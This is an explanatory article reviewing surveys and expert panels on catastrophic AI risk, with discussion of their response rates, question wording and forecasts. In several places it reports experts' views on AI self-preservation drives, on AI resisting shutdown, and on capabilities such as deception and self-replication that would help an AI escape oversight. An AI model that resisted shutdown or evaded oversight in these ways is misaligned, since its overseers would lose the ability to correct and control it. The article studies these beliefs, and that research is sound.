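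For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democratic norms. The experts did this both for a "business as usual" future, in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and for one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

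Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers or states cutting corners in a race), weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), and competitive dynamics had a 16.6% chance (12.0% to 21.6%).

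These numbers aren't directly comparable with the much less alarming AI Impacts medians, because the outcomes are very different. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and a single bad hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in damage. The figures are also means, not medians. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

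The panel's answers imply at least a 21.5% chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030, since that is the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. If the risks were independent, with 18 of them at exactly 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89%, but the risks overlap a lot, so the answers don't imply anything that high. It's easier to believe that experts put the chance at 21.5% or more if, given the low threshold, they were often thinking of a very expensive accident.

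Loss of control is again hard to find in the ranking, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides it among several of its 24 risks. One is AI pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, which is the usual picture of active loss of control. Another, close to passive loss of control, is the loss of human agency and autonomy, described as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions in a way that diminishes human control. Neither risk made the top five.

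AI with conflicting goals and the loss of human agency both probably ranked lower when the experts assumed that pragmatic precautions were in place. The experts still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Conflicting goals and the loss of human agency were therefore between 5% and 10% each.

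However, the top-ranked risk, "dangerous capabilities", has a lot to do with control. It includes deception, awareness of the system's own situation, and the ability to spread copies of itself, all of which would help an AI escape oversight. It also includes skills such as weapons design that people could misuse without any loss of control, and the study doesn't separate the two kinds. In the International AI Safety Report's terms, the panel seems more worried about AI's capabilities than about its propensity to use them against people. A race between developers could also give AI the opportunity to do so, if it leads them to deploy systems before testing them properly.

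The panel isn't a sample of AI researchers. MIT lists professors, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. Many of them study or manage these dangers for a living, and policymakers or bankers may know little about how developers train a model. The experts could also influence one another over the three rounds, which helps clear up misunderstandings but makes their final answers less independent than 272 separate opinions would be.

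## Which researchers worry most, and what do they disagree about?

Safety researchers worry most about AI, as we would expect from their choice of job. Among other researchers, concern differs little by employer or seniority. Researchers' main disagreements include whether people will always be able to switch an AI system off, and what will happen once AI does most AI research. No large survey seems to report whether people who build autonomous systems are more worried than their colleagues, though a small set of interviews from 2022 provides slight evidence that they might be.

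### Tools or agents?

Severin Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was taking part in. That fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

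Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For this survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agree (all) | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
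| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

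These groups are so small that the differences between academics and industry staff could easily be chance. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7), so there were almost certainly seven of them, and the industry averages are consistent with 14 people. The gaps between safety researchers and academics on the off switch and on whether the risks are overstated are probably too big to be chance, but seven people who mostly came through one fellowship may not be typical of safety researchers elsewhere.

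The three groups are closest on self-preservation. About half of all respondents expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and safety researchers are only slightly more convinced of this than academics. The groups differ far more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed that people always could, because their answers add up to nine, only two points above the lowest possible total. An academic and a safety researcher may therefore both expect an AI to resist being shut down but disagree about whether it would succeed.

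Field sorts the answers into two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who think future AIs will have no goals of their own tend to think that the risks are overstated and that we can turn AIs off, and to want AGI sooner. These are only tendencies, though. If the same people rated every statement, at least 20% of respondents agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (the two shares, 77% and 43%, add up to 120%).

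That combination is reasonable, because someone can think the public debate exaggerates a danger that engineers should still take seriously. The statement about concern also doesn't mention AGI or losing control, so the 77% includes people who worry about very different kinds of catastrophe. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow harms such as fake news and growing inequality.

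The 42% figure has a similar problem, because the statement combines two claims. Someone like Stuart Russell, who worried about a superintelligence he thought was decades away, would have had to disagree with it, and so would someone who expects AGI in five years.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. His respondents knew machine learning well, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

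People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Part of this gap probably comes from the safety researchers. About 23% of respondents, or some 20 to 25 people, were familiar with the term. If they included all seven safety researchers, then a little over 20% of the others in that group agreed about the off switch. That is still well below 41%, but it amounts to three or four people. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it.

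Field's survey included an experiment testing whether a short text would change respondents' opinions. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four texts. Three warned about AI or other technologies: an excerpt by Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and people learn only so much from one short text. Still, the result gives little support to the view that sceptics just need to hear the arguments.

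An earlier project gives mixed evidence. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI and published most of the transcripts as *Interviews*. Gates had picked 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. Only 41% of the participants had heard of AI alignment, and they were only slightly more likely than the others to accept the argument that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Thirty people accepted it without having heard of alignment. But five or six months later, about half of the participants said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

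In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that people may have thought about the subject because they were already concerned. The gap is much bigger in another of their comparisons, where 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave it at least 10%, so the medians are safer to use.

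### What happens when AI develops AI?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify or speed up every other AI risk. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power, and six raised people losing their jobs or their relevance.

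The 80% figure doesn't describe the field, because the interviewers chose people who already had an interest in the subject. They invited 182 researchers and recruited participants in three ways:

- seven had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion";
- eight came from conference workshops on related topics, such as self-improving models and AI agents for science;
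- ten came through recommendations from other participants, or through contacts made in a training programme for alignment researchers.

The group included seven researchers at frontier labs, four former frontier lab researchers, and nine academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Most of them expected AI to become very good at writing code, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be and what would follow it. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, partly because even people can rarely recognise such an idea in advance.

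Fifteen of the 25 separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Sixteen doubted for technical reasons that AI progress would become explosive, most commonly because computing power is limited. If 20 saw a severe risk and 16 had these doubts, at least 11 did both. People can therefore worry about automated AI research without expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors at an ever faster rate. Progress somewhat faster than regulators and safety researchers can manage would be enough reason to worry.

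The interviewees also disagreed about whether companies would release AI systems with these research abilities. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep the systems for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release.

The wider field was less convinced that progress would be explosive, at least in 2023. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 299 people judged an argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, it could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument was probably right, 47% thought it was probably wrong, and the rest put the chances at about even.

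Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that they discuss these scenarios at work with their leaders' encouragement. An academic said that someone who raised them at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One former lab researcher attributed the difference to seeing firsthand how quickly models had improved and how often sceptics' arguments had proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab, and labs need to impress investors. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

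The interviews can't show how common each view is, either. Field identified the themes without a second reader to check them, and Claude sorted participants' positions for some of the comparisons. The interviews are also a year old. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's own ratings, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The academics who saw major obstacles may have changed their minds since, or may think the hardest part is still to come.

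### Employer, seniority and region

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents in academia and in industry both gave a median 5% chance of extinction, so the divide between labs and universities doesn't appear there. But "industry" covers far more than frontier labs, and this comparison could easily hide a difference between lab staff and everyone else.

Seniority makes little difference either. AI Impacts compared the share of people who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence:

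| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Highly cited researchers are about as concerned as other researchers. Those who have spent decades in one field are somewhat less concerned, perhaps because they remember earlier promises about AI that weren't met, but almost half of them still think there is at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

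Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. They also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner. The difference in opinion about extinction may be small, as with the other jumps between 5% and 10%. When asked about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, respondents from every region gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

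The evidence on gender is inconsistent. Women in the AI Impacts survey tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, women were more likely than respondents overall to think an AI catastrophe was plausible.

### Does building autonomous systems make people more worried?

That 2022 survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), shows that researchers were taking catastrophe seriously before their field had many agents. It surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents mostly worked on things like machine translation, text generation and ways to interpret models. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible.

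Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in the field (53%).

Someone who put the chance at only 2% could have called it "plausible" and agreed. But nuclear war is an extreme outcome, and some respondents commented that they would have agreed to a milder version. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions at all, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the system.

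Michael and colleagues looked for opinions that tend to occur together and found a loose cluster. People who thought a catastrophe was plausible also tended to think that most NLP research was of dubious value and that work on explaining models was on the wrong track. They may well fear that someone will put unreliable software in charge of something important, and not just that machines will become too clever. The statement covers both fears, because even a crude program that misreads radar data could start a nuclear war if a government let it launch missiles.

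Some researchers who don't build agents also worry about AI, but the big surveys don't show whether those who do build them worry more. Michael and colleagues asked respondents for their subfields, but no subfield appears among the ten strongest links they list between people's backgrounds and their answers. Grace and colleagues asked people which area of AI they had worked in longest, but they report no results on risk by area. They have released the anonymised responses, so anyone could make the comparison if the file includes those answers.

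The closest evidence comes from Gates's 97 interviews. An analysis of them grouped the researchers by how they described their own work. In reinforcement learning and in robotics, the two groups closest to autonomous systems, more than 60% accepted the argument about alignment at some point in the conversation, compared with fewer than half in computer vision and in language.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Splitting 97 people among a dozen or so fields leaves very few in each. The analysis also grouped the researchers a second way, using their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the two methods often gave different results. Fewer than half of deep-learning researchers accepted the argument under the first method, but 65% did under the second. Gates has written that the very low response rate biased the sample. Researchers could also accept the argument without being worried,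 particularly in early 2022, when few people had used an agent built on a language model.

There are good reasons to expect researchers who build agents to be either more or less worried about losing control of AI than other researchers. They see what agents can do before anyone else does, which might alarm them, but they also see how often agents fail at simple tasks, which might reassure them. Those who find the work frightening may avoid it or quit, leaving calmer colleagues behind. Others may take it up because they are worried and want to make agents safer.

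A survey could show which effect is stronger. Respondents would report what they had worked on in the past two years and how much a user could intervene in the systems they built, perhaps using the five levels of autonomy described earlier. They would then all answer the same question about losing control of AI, including losses of control short of catastrophe.

The number of agent builders would limit how precise the answer is. Suppose 2,000 people respond and 10% of them build agents. If about half of each group gives a worried answer, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the survey splits people among several versions of the question, as AI Impacts does, and only 660 get the relevant one, the margin is nearly 13 points. A survey that invited extra agent builders could measure the difference more precisely for the same money.

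The comparison would also have to account for employers. A hypothetical survey might cover 100 people at frontier labs, 80 of whom build agents, and 900 at universities, 100 of whom do. Suppose half of the lab staff and 30% of the academics are worried, whether or not they build agents. Then 70 of the 180 agent builders (39%) would be worried, compared with 250 of the other 820 people (30%). Building agents would seem to make people more worried, even though the whole difference came from where they worked. Comparing agent builders only with other researchers at the same kind of employer would remove this error.

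Even then, a single survey couldn't show whether the work had changed anyone's mind. Someone would have to survey the same researchers again a few years later and see whether those who had moved into agent work had become more worried than those who hadn't.

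## How far can the survey numbers be trusted?

The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but weak evidence of how likely one is. Most published objections concern the AI Impacts surveys. Katja Grace has replied to many of these objections in her FAQ, and her replies about who took part are stronger than her replies about what the answers mean.

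### The people who didn't answer

In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and 1,489 of them answered one of the extinction questions. Of those, 51% (about 759 people) gave a probability of at least 10%. Nobody knows what the other 18,385 would have said, so the share among everyone invited depends on what we assume about them:

| Non-responders who would have given at least 10% | Share of everyone invited |
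|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| A quarter | 27% |
| Half | 50% |
| All | 96% |

These figures are approximate because some invitations were sent by mistake. By Portfolio's figures, AI Impacts discarded 23% of the responses because they came from people invited by mistake. If the same share of all invitations was mistaken, about 15,300 people were eligible, and the range narrows only to 5–95%.

The arithmetic alone therefore rules out almost nothing. But the extremes are implausible because they require 18,385 people to agree with one another, and AI researchers disagree. The 27% row is more plausible. It is right only if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were nearly three times as likely to answer as the rest (14% against 5%).

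The invitation seems unlikely to have produced a difference that large, because it didn't mention risk. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who didn't finish had been the least worried people in the sample, the 2023 median would still have been 5%.

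Safety researchers probably did answer more often than others. Grace accepts this, and recalls that a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. However, only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which nearly any safety researcher would say. Even if all of them were safety researchers who gave at least 10%, removing them would only lower the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 46.5% to about 40%.

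AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't responded in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that most groups had answered at similar rates, but women answered at about 66% of the overall rate and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%. The second group tends to give higher probabilities of extinction, so its lower response rate makes the results less alarming. If worry affected the response rate about as much as gender did, making worried researchers 1.5 times as likely to answer, the 51% in the 2024 survey would correspond to about 41% of everyone invited.

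Some researchers decline surveys because of their opinions, and demographic checks can't detect this. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined the 2023 survey after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are far too few for an estimate, but suppose a tenth of all non-respondents stayed away for reasons like these and all of them would have given less than 10%. If the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the overall share giving 10% or more would be 46%.

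Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people, who get less email, and people keen to make their views heard. Seniority made little difference to the 2023 answers, so junior respondents probably didn't distort them much. Her other complaint, that AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, is harder to answer. Many of those researchers would presumably rank discrimination or surveillance above extinction, and the results don't cover them.

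The true share seems much more likely to be in the forties than 27%, let alone 4%. Grace suggests paying some invitees far more than $50 to see whether the additional people who respond give different answers.

### Why a high response rate isn't enough

AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate in 2023 as normal for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It also contrasts its 15% with 4% for the UCL survey, which is a little unfair because the 4% includes only the responses that the UCL team analysed. Calculated the same way, the response rate for the 2024 AI Impacts survey was 8%.

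Response rates matter less than this argument suggests. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Of about 180 people in the audience, 129 (72%) answered a questionnaire before the talk, a response rate nearly five times that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Yet *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI authors.

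The high response rate didn't make the sample representative, because it only measures how many people in the group answered, and most of the selection happened when the group formed. People who think the danger is nonsense seldom go to hear someone explain it. The AI Impacts survey has a low response rate but a much better starting list, since it tries to contact every author from six venues.

Not all of the gap comes from self-selection. The Harvard version of the question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and two years of rapid progress separated the surveys. The study also includes a comparison with identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. This comparison is also imperfect, because the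 audience was older and mostly from outside the university.

The audience's answers were also easy to change. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median was in the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability than before and none gave a lower one. They may have learned something, or they may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Either way, a newcomer's first answer to such a question isn't a settled belief.

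Interviews with prominent researchers have the same selection problem. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published videos of 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and recruited a disproportionate number from safety teams. The interviews show that some people inside these companies are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

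### Do the questions put the idea in people's heads?

Dietterich argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human extinction. He also objects that some questions make people assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts. This second objection applies to the question about HLMI's long-run effects, but not to the extinction questions, which refer only to future AI advances or systems. A researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0% to those.

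Reading about extinction may itself make people more worried, and the survey's design provides a way to test this. Half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. If there is an effect, their answers should differ from those of the other half.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction, what it would be capable of or when. One version of the question does name a mechanism, people's inability to control AI, and the answers to it were no lower. But van Erven is right that two people who both answer 5% may be imagining very different events. Grace similarly concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for other terrible outcomes,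 which some respondents mentioned in their comments.

Other critics object that AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and she says it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce it. That is a reasonable defence of how she collects the answers, but funding could still influence which questions get asked, since people who worry about extinction are more likely to pay for a survey about it.

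The most worrying evidence that wording affects people's answers comes from a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which the FAQ also describes. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than the estimates people gave when asked in the usual way. If AI researchers would react the same way, those who reported a 5% chance might have given a tiny one if asked in this format.

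Grace doubts that this explains her results, because someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also says that, as far as she knows, nobody has observed such an extreme effect more than once. Both points are fair, but giving a random tenth of respondents the "1 in X" version in the next survey would be an easy way to settle the matter.

### The same machines, 56 years apart

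Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098.

These two dates should be nearly the same. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, and an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does, they could do the surgeon's job. Both questions exclude jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both are about whether automation is feasible rather than whether anyone would adopt it.

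Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, which has appeared in every round. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. They do identify two differences between the sets of questions that might contribute:

- People who answer the occupations question first estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to go. They therefore reach the main question with a very difficult case in mind.
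- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science will continue without major disruption. Some of the people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters.

The word "task" may also make people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" reminds them of everything else people do at work.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a number of years or a probability. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 20. It asked others for the probability at fixed dates, and their median was 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40.

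Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, and used the median forecast where earlier analyses had used the mean. His combined estimate gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, 26 years later than the published date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap shows how much the date depends on choices made in the analysis. It doesn't show that 2073 is more accurate, since Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

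Adamczewski recommends reporting a range, such as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this range hides a lot of disagreement among the experts. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

The surveys give two dates for when researchers expect human-level AI, and citing only 2042 leaves out the later one. The trend is more reliable than either date, because both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. The size of the gap between the dates should also make us cautious about the extinction questions, where respondents have even less evidence for their answers.

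### What do AI researchers know about catastrophes?

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before answering, and AI Impacts doesn't ask them to justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues partly agree, describing the respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that will affect AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, take this criticism further. They argue that a forecast deserves trust if it rests on a record of similar events, as when an insurer estimates the chance of a car crash; on a well-tested theory, as when an astronomer works out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth; or on the forecaster's proven record of being right about this kind of question. Extinction from AI has no earlier cases and no accepted theory, and nobody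 has a record of predicting it. Researchers' percentages are therefore guesses, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make them any better.

This argument seems largely right about precise figures. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about forecasts of when AGI will arrive, writing that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes we know. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction could happen at most once and would leave nobody to check them.

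We can check experts' forecasts of more ordinary AI progress, and recent ones have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% after the survey closed. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

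Experts can underestimate the speed of AI progress without underestimating the danger. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it also gives researchers more capable systems to study, and a programming score doesn't measure either effect.

The wide spread of answers is another reason for caution. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers in the 2024 survey were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. He argues that outsiders can usually rely on an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here. Grace says that when answers vary this much, individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined judgement could still be good.

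Grace defends the questions on two other grounds. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. A survey can test that claim even if researchers' beliefs are wrong, because it only has to measure what they believe. She also argues that we can't avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is relying on a guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people may be better than one official's unstated guess.

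The first defence succeeds completely. The second is weaker, because the better-informed guess might still be bad, and a figure like 10% can look like a measurement once someone puts it into a cost-benefit calculation. A commenter on Hanania's article argued sensibly that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance would call for much the same response, since both are far higher than anyone should accept. On that view, the exact number matters much less than whether the true figure is closer to 5% or to one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most serious here, because we can't use the survey to tell which.

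### A panel with a different catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
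|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

The 10% in the last column does not confirm the 10% median in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, because the two questions describe different events. The institute's threshold would mean more than 800 million deaths at today's population, which is far short of extinction. Its question also leaves out disempowerment, in which people might survive but permanently lose control of their future.

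| What happens | Counts for the institute? | Counts for AI Impacts? |
|---|---|---|
| AI releases a virus that kills 15% of people in two years, and society recovers | Yes | No |
| AI takes power permanently, and hardly anyone dies | No | Yes |
| AI kills everyone in 2090 | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills everyone in 2130 | No | Yes, except in the 100-year version |

A person could give either question the higher probability without contradicting themselves. Someone who mainly fears engineered viruses might answer 10% to the institute's question and 1% to the AI Impacts question, while someone who mainly fears a slow loss of control that kills no one might do the reverse.

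The institute's figures also depend on the pace of progress. The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so an overall estimate needs a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier summary of the panel's forecasts, reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which would leave 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. This calculation is rough because it combines averages with medians from different surveys. A reader who checked the full results also argued that the summary had misreported the scenario probabilities.

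The same panel's estimates depend heavily on how severe an event the question describes. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. A journalist could call either event a catastrophe, and so could report that the same experts think a catastrophe by 2050 is more likely than not, or that they give it at most a 5% chance.

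In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the institute asked about both extinction and the 10% threshold. AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 12% that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave about 0.4% and 2%. Both groups considered the smaller catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction. The experts' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion between the groups did little to narrow the gap. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) says that the tournament put the chance of extinction near 3%, but omits the superforecasters' much lower estimate.

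It's unclear whether the superforecasters or the AI experts deserve more trust. Most of the superforecasters qualified through a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the American intelligence services, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They had to be in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year, and they continued to predict world events well for several years. The AI experts generally have no such record. But the tournaments tested forecasts that researchers could check within a few years, and skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to forecasts about an unprecedented technology that extend to 2100. The experts may know more about AI, but they have often chosen to study it because they think it matters enormously.

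### What happens to the numbers in the news

Many people see these results only in shortened form, in a headline or an interview. For example, Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, told the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it."

Half of the AI authors who answered the survey put the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more. Reporting this as a 10% chance of extinction makes the result sound worse than it was, because some of the 10% is for outcomes in which people survive. The survey also didn't include the condition "if we keep building it". Some respondents may have given a low answer because they expect governments to step in, and might have given a higher one if told to assume that nobody would. Adding that condition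 to the reported result could therefore understate the risk they would see if building continued.

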